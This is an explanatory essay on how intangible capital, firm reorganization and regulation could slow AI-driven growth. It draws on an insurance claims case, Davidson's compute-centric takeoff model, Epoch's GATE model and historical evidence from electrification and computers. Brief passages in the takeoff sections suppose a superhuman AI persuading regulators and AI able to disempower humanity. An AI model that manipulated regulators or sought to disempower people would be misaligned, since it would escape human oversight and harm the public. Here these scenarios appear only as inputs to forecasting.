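# Intangible capital, reorganization and the productivity J-curve: how much they could slow AI-driven growth

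## From what AI can do to what firms do with it

Intangible capital consists of lasting productive assets without physical form, such as redesigned processes, software, data, staff training and management practices. Firms build a lot of it whenever they adopt a major new technology, and this takes time. Economists have used this delay to explain why electricity and computers raised productivity so long after their invention. Forecasting how fast artificial intelligence will raise economic growth therefore requires estimating how long firms will need to put it to use.

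### One insurance claim

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how the insurer handles claims in Australia for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. In July 2025 it launched a system of seven AI agents, programs that each carry out one step and pass on the result. One agent plans the workflow and another monitors data security. Others check that the policy covers spoiled food, look for a weather event that matches the claim, search for signs of fraud and work out a payout. An audit agent then writes a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The claim reaches that employee less than five minutes after the customer files it. Allianz says that claims under 500 Australian dollars used to take several days and now take one day or a few hours.

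These figures come from Allianz itself and measure speed, not the cost of handling a claim. An AI that can assess claims lowers an insurer's costs only after the insurer has made a number of other changes.

Much of what a claims adjuster (the person who investigates a loss and settles the amount) knows about a case is in notes, letters and medical reports. According to *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), actuaries, who estimate what claims will cost, rely mainly on structured numbers and use the free text only after claims staff and data teams have processed it by hand. A language model could read the text and fill in fields such as injury type or treatment status. But the insurer should first define those fields, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out, so that the same wording is read the same way in every claim. For example,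 the insurer has to decide what counts as "treatment complete."

The staff time AI saves also depends on approval rules, so AI of the same quality can save quite different amounts even within one company. The Texas Department of Insurance expects a person to review and agree with every consequential decision an insurer makes with AI before the insurer acts on it (*Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26*, 2026). Texas law also reserves the adjustment of losses for licensed adjusters. A Texas insurer whose AI never misjudged a claim would therefore still have to pay people to check its consequential decisions. Firms also set their own rules. In Australia, Allianz leaves every food-spoilage payout to an employee. In its German pet insurance, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports.

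Liability is less settled. The trade paper Insurance Day notes that liability in insurance has traditionally rested on human decisions, the contract and compliance with regulation, which leaves open who answers for an AI system's error. In August 2026 papers from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, a speaker explains that an operational problem with a claims tool becomes a regulatory one if the tool treats customers inconsistently, and a financial one if its mistakes affect payments or the information behind the insurer's reserves. An insurer that takes this seriously will want tests, logs and a named person in charge before it uses the tool on large claims.

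Staff roles change too. Allianz trains its claims handlers to interpret and challenge the AI's recommendations, passes possible rejections to experienced people, and gives managers dashboards that compare the AI's output with how claims ended. Allianz says handlers now spend less time on routine checks and more on difficult cases. That may well be good for customers, but it saves the insurer money only if it settles more claims with the freed hours or pays for fewer hours.

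The software also has to connect to other systems and data. The coverage check needs the policy database, the weather check needs a record of storms, and a payout needs the payments system. In Allianz's automated process for simple claims, software reads an uploaded invoice, compares fields such as the date and policy number with the policy data, and sends uncertain cases to a person. Where no such link exists, an employee copies details from one screen to another, which takes up part of the time the AI saved.

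Most insurers are still at an early stage of using AI. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Most of those had got no further than a proof of concept. They cited data privacy and security, possible problems with regulatory compliance, and a shortage of skilled staff as obstacles. BCG's *The AI-First Property and Casualty Insurer* reports that only 38% of property and casualty insurers get value at scale from AI in core workflows, and attributes this to firms adding AI to processes designed for people. BCG sells advice on redesigning processes, so it has an interest in that diagnosis, though the obstacles insurers cited to EIOPA also went beyond the technology itself.

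### The economists' terms

Economists call a technology general-purpose when most industries can use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), the most influential paper in this debate, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson take these criteria from earlier work by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg and judge that AI potentially meets them.

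A general-purpose technology yields little without complementary investment, which is spending on the processes, skills and products that let a firm use it. An insurer makes this kind of investment when it pays people to define its claims fields or train its adjusters. According to *The Productivity J-Curve*, a new general-purpose technology would raise output at once, and in ways statisticians could easily measure, if firms did not have to transform their processes. Earlier research cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of software developers, found that the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only alongside reorganized workflows, new skills and more decentralized decisions.

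Complementary investment mostly creates intangible capital. For an insurer, this includes defined claims fields, tested approval rules and adjusters' new skills, all of which stay useful for years. Reorganization is the part of this investment that changes the firm's workflows, roles, layout and management. An insurer reorganizes when it stops giving each claim to one adjuster from start to finish, lets software handle the routine cases, and sets up a small team for the cases the software passes on.

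The adoption lag is the time between AI being able to do a task and AI doing it in ordinary production. It is longer than the adoption project itself because it includes the time before anyone at the firm has tried. Allianz says it took the Australian system live in under 100 days, which is fast, but that counts only from the start of the project. The lag began when AI could first have done those checks. Allianz also deliberately limited the project to one kind of small claim. For complicated injury claims, the lag may not have ended yet.

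Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the growth in output that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. Economists calculate it as a remainder:

$$g_A = g_Y - s_K g_K - s_L g_L$$

Here $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, $s_K$ and $s_L$ are capital's and labour's shares of income, and $g_A$ is TFP growth. In an invented example, an insurer's output grows by 3% in a year, its capital by 4% and its labour by 1%. If capital's share is 40% and labour's 60%, growth in these inputs accounts for 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 percentage points of output growth. The other 0.8 points are TFP growth.

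Because TFP is a remainder, anything that economists fail to measure ends up in it. Suppose the same insurer had put 5% of its staff hours into rewriting approval rules and training people. Those hours still count as labour, but they settle no claims. Output growth drops by roughly 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, to zero, and measured TFP growth is −2.2%. This understates the firm's productivity growth, because its accounts leave out the new rules and skills it has built. When these later help to settle claims, measured TFP growth will be too high instead. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call this dip and later overshoot the productivity J-curve.

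### Why the accounts leave it out

Firms expense most intangible spending, meaning they subtract all of it from the current year's profit, as they do with the electricity bill. If they capitalized it, they would record it as an asset on the balance sheet and write it down over the years in which it is useful. According to the summary of J-curve research in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for scoring how much firms could gain from AI, firms expense process redesign, retraining and restructuring rather than capitalize them.

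The treatment follows from what accountants can verify. A server comes with an invoice and a resale price, and the firm plainly owns it. The months a claims manager spends on new approval rules appear in the accounts as ordinary salary, indistinguishable from months of ordinary work. The insurer also could not easily sell those rules to a competitor at a price an auditor could check. Training is harder still to treat as an asset, because the adjuster who received it can resign and take the skills elsewhere. When an outlay's future value is real but hard to measure, accountants take the cautious course and record it as an expense. Purchased software is the usual exception, and it is the intangible that most resembles a machine.

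The national accounts, which economists use to calculate TFP for whole countries, have much the same gap. Investors can value some of what the accounts leave out. *The Productivity J-Curve* gives the example of a firm that must train AI specialists every time it buys computers. The training is missing from the balance sheet, but shareholders expect it to pay off, so the firm's market value rises above the replacement cost of the assets on its books.

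### Delays and bottlenecks

Some of the insurer's obstacles only delay the gain. Defining the claims fields might take a year, for example, but once that is done the insurer gets the full gain.

A bottleneck lasts because some task stays scarce however abundant the others become. Suppose a handler spends an hour on each claim, fifty minutes on checks and ten on reviewing the file and deciding. If an AI takes over all the checks, review goes from a sixth of the handler's work to all of it, and the handler can settle six claims an hour instead of one. A model ten times better at checking would not raise that number as long as a person must still spend those ten minutes on each claim.

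Anyone forecasting growth from AI needs to know whether they face a delay or a bottleneck. A delay postpones the gains, while a bottleneck limits them until someone automates the scarce task or finds a way around it. The two can be hard to tell apart while they last. If Texas kept its expectation of human review for five years and then dropped it, the review would turn out to have been a delay.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson 2023) gives a reason to expect some bottlenecks to be short-lived. Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used to worry that AI might automate 90% of tasks and get stuck on the last 10%. He came to think that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would speed up AI research and attract so much money that AI would soon automate the rest. This argument works for tasks that are scarce because AI cannot yet do them, but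 much less well for tasks that people keep for themselves by law or out of mistrust. Davidson himself expects caution about handing decisions to AI to leave humans as a bottleneck "for some time".

### Two kinds of takeoff

Davidson's essay also introduced the distinction between capability takeoff and impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being able to do a modest share of cognitive tasks to nearly all of them. Impact takeoff is the period in which AI's effect on output goes from noticeable to transformative. An insurance-claims AI that passes every laboratory test contributes to capability takeoff, but it adds nothing to impact takeoff until an insurer uses it.

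He measures capability takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" allows for limited adaptation by the firm. World output was about 100 trillion dollars a year when he wrote, and roughly half of it went to labour, so AI that did 20% of that work would be worth some 10 trillion dollars a year. How much of that potential value AI actually adds depends on how many firms have changed their processes to use it.

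Davidson guessed that the takeoff in AI capabilities would take about three years. He guessed that the takeoff in actual use, from AI doing 20% of economic tasks to its doing more than 95%, would take about ten, provided the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people want. He gave three reasons for the difference: new technologies normally take decades to show up in growth, workers and organizations that stand to lose will resist, and people will be slow to trust AI with important decisions. He held this view weakly, because AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research and then release far more capable ones all at once, and a superhuman AI might persuade regulators quickly. He expected the two takeoffs to stay fairly close together within AI research, where there is less regulation and the developers are their own customers.

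The three-year and ten-year periods start at different moments, so subtracting one from the other does not give the delay caused by slow adoption. The three years start when AI *could* do a fifth of the tasks, and the ten start when it *does* them. Neither period includes the adoption lag between those dates.

### Four views of the delay

Some economists expect a long delay because firms will have to reorganize around AI, as they once did around electric motors and computers. Others expect AI to shorten the delay, since it can do part of the reorganizing and may require fewer changes to existing jobs than earlier machines did. A third group thinks a takeoff in AI capabilities does not depend on the wider economy, because AI can speed up AI research inside a few companies while other firms are still running pilots. A fourth group expects only modest productivity gains, even after firms have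 finished reorganizing.

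## What compute-based models of takeoff assume about adoption

Many forecasts of a fast takeoff come from compute-based models, which use computing power and the quality of algorithms to predict what AI will be able to do, how much work it will automate and how fast the economy will grow. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) sets out one of these, the Full Takeoff Model, and uses it to estimate that capability takeoff would take about three years. Later models borrow parts of it, including its treatment of adoption.

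### From computing power to automated tasks

The model begins with training, in which a developer adjusts an AI system's internal settings on large amounts of data. Developers count the computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Because better algorithms get more out of each operation, Davidson works with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithm quality. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, one operation counts as ten. The effective compute in the largest training run is then a product:

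$$\text{effective compute} = \text{dollars spent} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{algorithm quality}$$

The growth rates of these three factors add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

In Davidson's model, training compute determines which tasks AI can do. In his best-guess scenario, a system trained with 10³² effective FLOP can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and one trained with 10³⁶, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do all of them. The share rises gradually in between, so capability takeoff is the time developers need to multiply effective compute by 10,000. This factor is a guess based on evidence such as how abilities vary with brain size and how language models improved as they grew, and Davidson considers anything from about 10 to about 100 million plausible.

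Every running copy of an AI system uses computing power, so runtime compute limits how many AIs can work at once. Davidson counts a task as automated only when there is enough runtime compute to replace everyone who does it. His full account, the *Takeoff speeds report*, gives the example of email. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can take over the task only once it can write more than a billion equally useful ones. This requirement rarely limits automation in the simulations, because a world with enough chips to train a very capable system can also run a great many copies of it.

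Automation then feeds back into training. AI that does part of the research on chips and algorithms speeds up that research, and AI that does part of the economy's other work raises output, which leaves more money for the next training run. Without this feedback, effective compute grows about 0.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross. Davidson describes that case as roughly what would happen if developers only ever used their AIs for demonstrations. A more careful calculation gives about twelve years without help from AI and about five with it. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs and got a median of 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

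Even capability takeoff depends on some adoption. The fall from twelve years to five happens only if AI developers and chipmakers put AI to work as soon as it can do their tasks, and Davidson expects short lags there. The model also assumes that investors speed up spending on AI once it could readily automate 6% of tasks, whether or not anyone is using it for them. Davidson says that either revenue from AI products or impressive demonstrations could prompt this spending, but he models neither in detail. If investors wait for revenue, slow adoption would also slow the growth of training runs.

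### How automation becomes growth

A much simpler equation than Davidson's is enough to show how automation turns into economic growth:

$$Y = K^{0.5} \, L^{0.5(1-f)} \, C^{0.5f}$$

$Y$ is output, $K$ is physical capital such as machines and buildings, $L$ is human labour, $C$ is the effective compute that runs AI, and $f$ is the share of labour tasks that AI does. Capital and labour tasks each have a weight of one half, matching Davidson's round figure that half of world output goes to labour. AI takes a share $f$ of labour's half, and people keep the rest.

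While $f$ stays constant, the growth rates follow from the exponents:

$$g_Y = 0.5\,g_K + 0.5(1-f)\,g_L + 0.5f\,g_C$$

AI's contribution to growth is the last term, $0.5 f g_C$. If AI does 60% of labour tasks and the compute that runs it doubles every year (100% growth), the term is 0.5 × 0.6 × 100% = 30% a year. This approximation is accurate for small growth rates but overstates large ones. In the full equation, doubling $C$ multiplies output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the exact figure is 23%. Both figures are far above the roughly 3% a year that the world economy grows without AI in Davidson's model. If $f$ is rising too, output also changes as AI takes over new tasks.

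In the equation, enough compute can make up for any shortage of people or machines, which Davidson's model does not allow. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, his model uses three production functions with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The elasticity in a CES function sets how easily one input can replace another, and Davidson chooses values at which scarce inputs hold back total output. If AI automates a share $x$ of tasks, his simplified formulas raise output by a factor between $1/(1-x)$ and $1/(1-x)^3$. At $x = 0.5$ that is between two and eight, however many AIs are running. He also guesses that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise GDP only about sixfold without additional machines and equipment.

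The Full Takeoff Model therefore does contain bottlenecks, and fairly strict ones. It is missing most of the delays.

The lower of those two factors leaves out a delay. Output doubles when AI takes over half of all tasks because the people who did them move to the other half, and in the model they move at once. That is close to the truth for a claims handler who stops checking invoices and spends more time reviewing files, but much less realistic for someone whose whole occupation disappears. Davidson lists instant reallocation among the model's limitations and says it matters most if early systems automate entire jobs.

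### What "readily" includes

In the output equation, $f$ should be the share of work that AI actually does, but Davidson's model uses the share that AI could *readily* do. By his definition, AI could readily do a task if it would be profitable for organizations to make the engineering and workflow changes the task requires, and if they could make those changes within a year by making it one of their priorities.

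Davidson's test is stricter than passing a benchmark, because it excludes tasks that an AI could handle only after years of restructuring. Allianz's food-spoilage claims would probably qualify, since the company took its system live in under 100 days. A complicated injury claim might not, even if an AI could read every document in the file.

But the second condition concerns how long the changes would take at a firm that gave them priority, and most firms have other priorities. It also leaves out the time before a firm starts and any regulatory requirement that a person approve the decision. Once there is enough runtime compute, the simulation treats every task that passes the test as automated. If AI could readily do 60% of labour tasks but firms used it for only 10%, the shortcut above would give growth of 5% a year from AI instead of 30%.

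Davidson's definition starts takeoff when AI can *readily* do 20% of tasks. Reorganizing a job so that AI can do a fifth of it is often hard, because the tasks depend on each other and one person holds the context. The harder this is, the more capable an AI must be to reach the 20% threshold, and the closer it already is to doing all tasks. Difficulty with partial automation therefore makes takeoff start later and last less time. With a gap of two orders of magnitude instead of four, Davidson's rough calculation, which assumes no help from AI, gives two to three years instead of eight. A short capability takeoff can therefore follow a period of very slow adoption.

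Davidson's slides for a talk on his model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list among its limitations that it "Assumes no lag between developing and deploying AI". This assumption matters most for the growth figures. In the median simulation, two years before AI can readily automate everything, world output is doubling every 2.4 years. One year before, it is doubling every 0.7 years. Davidson says these rates are very probably too high because the model has no deployment lags.

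He also adjusted his estimate of capability takeoff by hand. He expected takeoff to take about 30% longer in general because of lags in using AI for AI research, slow reallocation of workers and tasks such as gathering data. But he added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year, because capabilities might jump suddenly. His median stayed at three years, while his 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20.

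### Three years of capability, ten years of use

Davidson's ten-year estimate for the spread of AI's actual use is his own judgment rather than an output of the model. It allows for the slow adoption, resistance and caution that the model omits.

His model concentrates on capabilities because he thinks he can forecast them better. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he writes that the speed of AI's impact is probably the more important question. But forecasting it requires everything needed to forecast capabilities, plus assumptions about regulation, scarce physical equipment and the work of fitting AI into firms. He reports some measures of economic impact but warns that they ignore various possible delays.

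Together, the two estimates imply that AI may be able to do nearly every cognitive task years before it does most of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when someone first builds AI that could disempower humanity. That sum corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, while he expects AI to be able to do more than 60% of them by then. He says the 15% figure is especially shaky.

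### GATE and its frictions

*GATE* (2025) is a later model from Epoch AI, the research organization that also programmed Davidson's simulation. It keeps his central idea. AI automates only the small share of tasks it already does until effective compute passes a threshold. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then raises that share by the same amount until it reaches 100%. The model's economics are more elaborate than Davidson's. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls all the economy's resources, chooses how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital to maximize the benefit people get from consumption over time.

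GATE includes adjustment costs, meaning that it costs more to expand quickly than slowly. For physical capital the formula is

$$I_K = I_k + \frac{a_K I_k^2}{2K}$$

where $K$ is the existing capital stock, $I_k$ is the amount the planner adds, $I_K$ is what the planner pays for it, and $a_K$ sets how severe the friction is. Take an invented economy with a capital stock of 100 and $a_K$ equal to 2. Adding 10 units costs 11, and adding 50 units costs 75, so five times as much capital costs nearly seven times as much. For computing hardware Epoch makes the costs rise even more steeply, since chip factories take around two years to build and the supply chain relies on specialized equipment.

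These costs apply to things that firms can buy or build. GATE includes labour, physical capital, chips, hardware and software efficiency, effective compute and the largest training run, but no stock of intangible capital. An insurer in this economy pays extra to install servers quickly, but nothing to define its claims fields or test its approval rules. Raising $a_K$ would slow the installation of servers but not the reorganization. Once a training run enables AI to do a task, the planner can assign compute to it immediately, and does so if the gain is worth the compute.

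The model offers two extreme assumptions about workers. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks without friction. Users can instead assume that nobody moves and that workers whose tasks are automated leave the labour force. The *GATE* paper calls the default a relatively aggressive estimate and the alternative extremely conservative, and acknowledges that both leave out retraining, job search and moves between regions. An optional setting makes the planner unsure how far automation will go, which can postpone investment. This uncertainty is about what AI will be able to do, not how hard it will be for firms to use it.

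Some of what GATE omits could speed up growth. The model holds productivity outside AI constant, so AI cannot speed up research in medicine or materials, and Epoch AI thinks this may make the estimates too conservative. Epoch AI's documentation recommends the model for broad patterns and calls its numerical predictions much less reliable.

| Friction | Davidson's model | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI cannot yet do hold back output | Yes | Yes |
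| Expanding chip supply | Delay between chip research and production | Cost rises with the speed of expansion |
| Workers changing tasks | Immediate | Immediate by default, impossible in the alternative |
| Retraining and job search | Left out | Left out |
| Reorganization of firms | Part of the definition of "readily", but takes no time | Left out |
| Regulation of where firms may use AI | Left out | Left out |

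### Delays in building things

Another growth model, published in parts on the forum LessWrong, does include explicit time lags. It examines how fast an economy could expand its physical production once AGI exists. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, a planner holds consumption at its current level and reinvests all additional output to maximize growth. *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* then gives each sector a construction time from industry data. Heavy-process industries such as semiconductors get a further deployment lag, because a finished plant needs long testing and adjustment before it reaches full production.

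Lags like these reduce growth more the faster an economy could otherwise grow. In a simplified example where capital produces more capital, the capital stock would grow at a continuous rate of 10% a year if new machines could be used immediately. If each machine instead takes a year to install, growth drops to about 9.1%. If the rate without the lag were 100%, the same lag would cut it to about 57%, because the economy would otherwise have built much more during that year.

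The series assumes that AGI eliminates regulatory time and shortens physical construction to the fastest times anyone has demonstrated. The deployment lag measures how long a new chip factory takes to reach full production. It does not include the time an insurer's staff take to change how they handle claims once their software works.

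## The case for long delays: electricity and computers

Economists who expect AI to raise growth slowly rely mainly on two precedents, the electrification of American factories and the spread of computers through American firms. In both cases, productivity did not clearly rise until decades after firms first used the technology. David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the pace of such a transformation depends on how hard it is to change the rest of the production system.

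### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In 1880 most American factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. Factories had to place machines in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When a line shaft broke, production stopped in an entire room or even the whole factory.

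Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison started selling electric power. Many early adopters only replaced the steam engine with a large motor and connected it to the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms in 1895. Electricity let the mill draw power from a dam upriver, but the mill kept its shafts and belts.

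In the 1890s some firms moved to group drive, in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting, spread over perhaps forty shops. A shop could now stop its own shafts when it had no work, or run them alone at night. Group drive also made new factory layouts possible. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with shops in six wings off the main building, a layout that belts from one central shaft could hardly have served. Within each group, though, the machines still had to line up along a shaft.

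Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, removed the last shafts. Managers could now arrange machines in the order a product passed through them, so workers spent less time moving materials. They could install overhead cranes where belts had been in the way and enlarge a department without rehanging shafts. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so firms could build lighter, single-storey plants.

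The direct saving on power from electric drive was small. Fuel or purchased electricity made up between about 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a product, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was only about 0.75% of total cost. The gain from rearranging the work was much larger. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers who often got 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. A 25% rise in output cuts the cost of labour and floor space per unit by a fifth. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power of shafts and belts.

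These men were enthusiasts speaking to other engineers, and Devine thinks early advocates of unit drive were probably well ahead of established practice, so their figures are better evidence of what a good conversion could achieve than of the average result.

### Why it took forty years

Devine brings together figures on electric power and productivity in American manufacturing:

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
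|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. David and Wright find the same break in manufacturing's total factor productivity, which grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

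One reason for the delay was the price and supply of power. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. Electric utilities then built large steam turbines and long transmission lines, and by 1919 purchased electricity ran 57% of the capacity. David and Wright date the real momentum of electrification to the years after 1914–1917, when the utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms.

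They attribute most of the slowness before the 1920s to old factories that still worked. A firm with a sound four-storey mill saved little by adding motors to it, and would have had to write off the building to get the larger gains. Many firms waited until the investment boom of the 1920s, when they were building new plants anyway.

The machines also had to change. Toolmakers had always built them for belts and pulleys, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described motors built into machine tools as a trend. Plugging in a motor did not automatically make a factory more productive, so in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and planning the installation for free.

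Only part of this delay involved intangible capital. Firms had to learn new layouts and toolmakers had to redesign their products, but firms also spent years waiting for cheap power and for old buildings to wear out. An insurer that adopts AI can rent it over the internet and has no old factory building to replace, although it may have claims software that still works well enough to keep. The forty years between the first factory motors and the boom of the 1920s are therefore a poor direct estimate of how long AI will take.

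### Disputes over the electricity story

David and Wright give electricity and the end of mass immigration from Europe about equal weight in explaining why American manufacturing productivity surged after the First World War. Immigration had brought in more than a million people a year before 1914. Industrial wages rose by 50% to 70% relative to prices within a decade, and employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a cause that affected nearly all of manufacturing. But cheap electricity and expensive labour both did, so the breadth of the surge doesn't show how much each contributed.

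TFP growth in British manufacturing also rose, from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% in 1924–1937, though this was far below the American rate. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, found that growth in output per worker accelerated in the United States, Britain and Japan but not in Germany, and that the acceleration went along with the spread of electricity. They estimate that the American trend began to speed up as early as 1906, well before unit drive was common.

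Ristuccia and Solomou were more sceptical twelve years later. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (2014), they added France, compared electricity use per worker in all five countries, and found no general productivity boost. In British data on 108 industries for 1930 and 1935, electricity use was at best moderately linked to output per worker.

A defender of the long-delay view could reply that the other countries were further behind. By the mid-1930s they used about as much electricity per worker as American factories had in 1920, when the American surge was only starting. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any later surge would count in its favour and a missing one would only mean that more time was needed. The 2014 results weaken the idea that a general-purpose technology reliably produces a surge much more than they weaken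 Devine's account of what unit drive let managers do.

The economic historian Alexander Field objects to the category of general-purpose technologies. As Ristuccia and Solomou report, he surveyed eleven lists of them and found that only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on every list. He considers the usual criteria subjective, and so restrictive that they can exclude technologies with large effects on growth. If economists classify a technology as general-purpose partly because a surge in growth followed it, they cannot use the category to predict the next surge.

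Steam is the weakest of Field's three cases. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that it contributed less to British productivity, and more slowly, than people had assumed. He found that its contribution became noticeable only after 1830, more than a century after Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712. The IMF (2025) explains that steam-powered sectors were at first too small a part of the economy to drive its growth, and that factories had to bring workers together under one roof. Much of the delay also came from the engines, which were of little use outside mining until engineers improved them. Even in 1870, coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacturing had two-thirds of Britain's steam power. The compute-based models of AI do include this kind of delay, in which the technology itself has to improve.

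### How fast factories changed once power was cheap

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, tested whether reorganization caused the long delay. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near hydroelectric plants got cheap power first. Industries that used a lot of power also had more to gain from it. The researchers measured the productivity gap between power-intensive and other industries in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, and compared it with the same gap in counties further away. This removes the effect of anything that helped a whole county or a whole industry.

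The gains came quickly. Energy-intensive industries near hydroelectric plants were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920, being near a plant had raised productivity by about 10% more in an energy-intensive industry than in one with low energy needs. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these industries also had more machinery per worker, a wider variety of occupations and fewer skilled craftsmen. When the researchers compared industries nationally, ignoring location, they found the long lags that earlier historians had described.

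Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that electricity's effects came slowly for the nation but very fast for places with cheap power. They acknowledge that cheaper energy alone may explain much of the gain. Devine reports that fuel was a small share of costs, so I expect cheaper energy to explain only part of a 10% difference, though power-hungry industries spent more on energy than the average firm. The study is also limited because it uses totals for each industry in each county, as few records of individual factories survive, and because it measures output per worker, which rises when firms buy more machines. It is still the best evidence that reorganization can take about a decade where a technology is clearly profitable.

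Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer used surviving records of individual plants to compare French mechanized cotton-spinning mills from around 1800 with mills from the 1840s. Spinning had moved from homes into factories, and nobody yet knew how to run such a factory well. Early mills varied enormously in productivity, and many were very unproductive. By the 1840s the least productive had disappeared. They found no such pattern in metallurgy and paper milling, where production was already in plants before the new machines came. They conclude that having to learn how to organize a factory held spinning back for decades. Some of that learning happened slowly, through the failure of badly organized mills.

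### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electric dynamos. Computers and related office machines supplied no more than 1.5% of the services of American business equipment in 1979, rising to 13.8% by 1990. David and Wright liken the spread of computers in the late 1980s to that of electricity in factories around 1900. They warn that this similarity shows only that it was too early to be disappointed, and that nobody can use it to predict whether or when productivity would surge.

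Growth in output per hour in American business rose from about 1.5% a year between the early 1970s and 1995 to roughly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, then fell back to about the old rate. Part of the acceleration came from companies that made computers and chips, whose gains did not depend on their customers reorganizing. Productivity growth also sped up in industries that used computers heavily, and three studies of firms help explain why.

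In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 and measured how much additional output went with additional computers. Over one-year periods, computers contributed about as much as they cost, as one would expect of an ordinary investment. Over periods of five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much.

The two economists argue that firms spent those years on training and new processes that the data did not record, so the larger figure is the joint return on the computers and these other investments. Some of the increase may come from errors in recording firms' computers, which distort one-year comparisons more than multi-year ones.

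Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt measured part of this unrecorded investment in a 2002 paper. They asked large American firms how much their employees worked in teams and made their own decisions, and matched about 300 firms' answers with data on their computers. Computers, this style of organization and skilled staff tended to occur together, and firms that combined them were more productive. In a 2000 survey article, *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt put the advantage at about 5% over firms with neither the computers nor the decentralized organization. Firms that bought computers without changing how people worked could do worse than firms that did neither. However, the firms described their organization only once, so well-managed firms may simply have done more of everything.

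In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen compared workplaces in Britain owned by American multinationals with those owned by other foreign multinationals. The American-owned workplaces got more out of their computers, mainly in the industries behind the American productivity surge. British workplaces also began to get more from their computers after American multinationals bought them, but not after takeovers by other multinationals. The economists then combined data on computers with their own survey of management practices in European firms, and traced most of the American advantage to how firms hired, promoted, rewarded and dismissed people.

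These workplaces operated in the same country under the same laws and could buy the same computers, so the difference came from intangible capital that the owner brought. Long delays are therefore more plausible for firms that have to discover good practices themselves than for firms that can copy them or are taken over by a better-run company.

### Whether lags have shortened

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries to estimate how long each country took to adopt each technology after its invention. The average was 45 years, and countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

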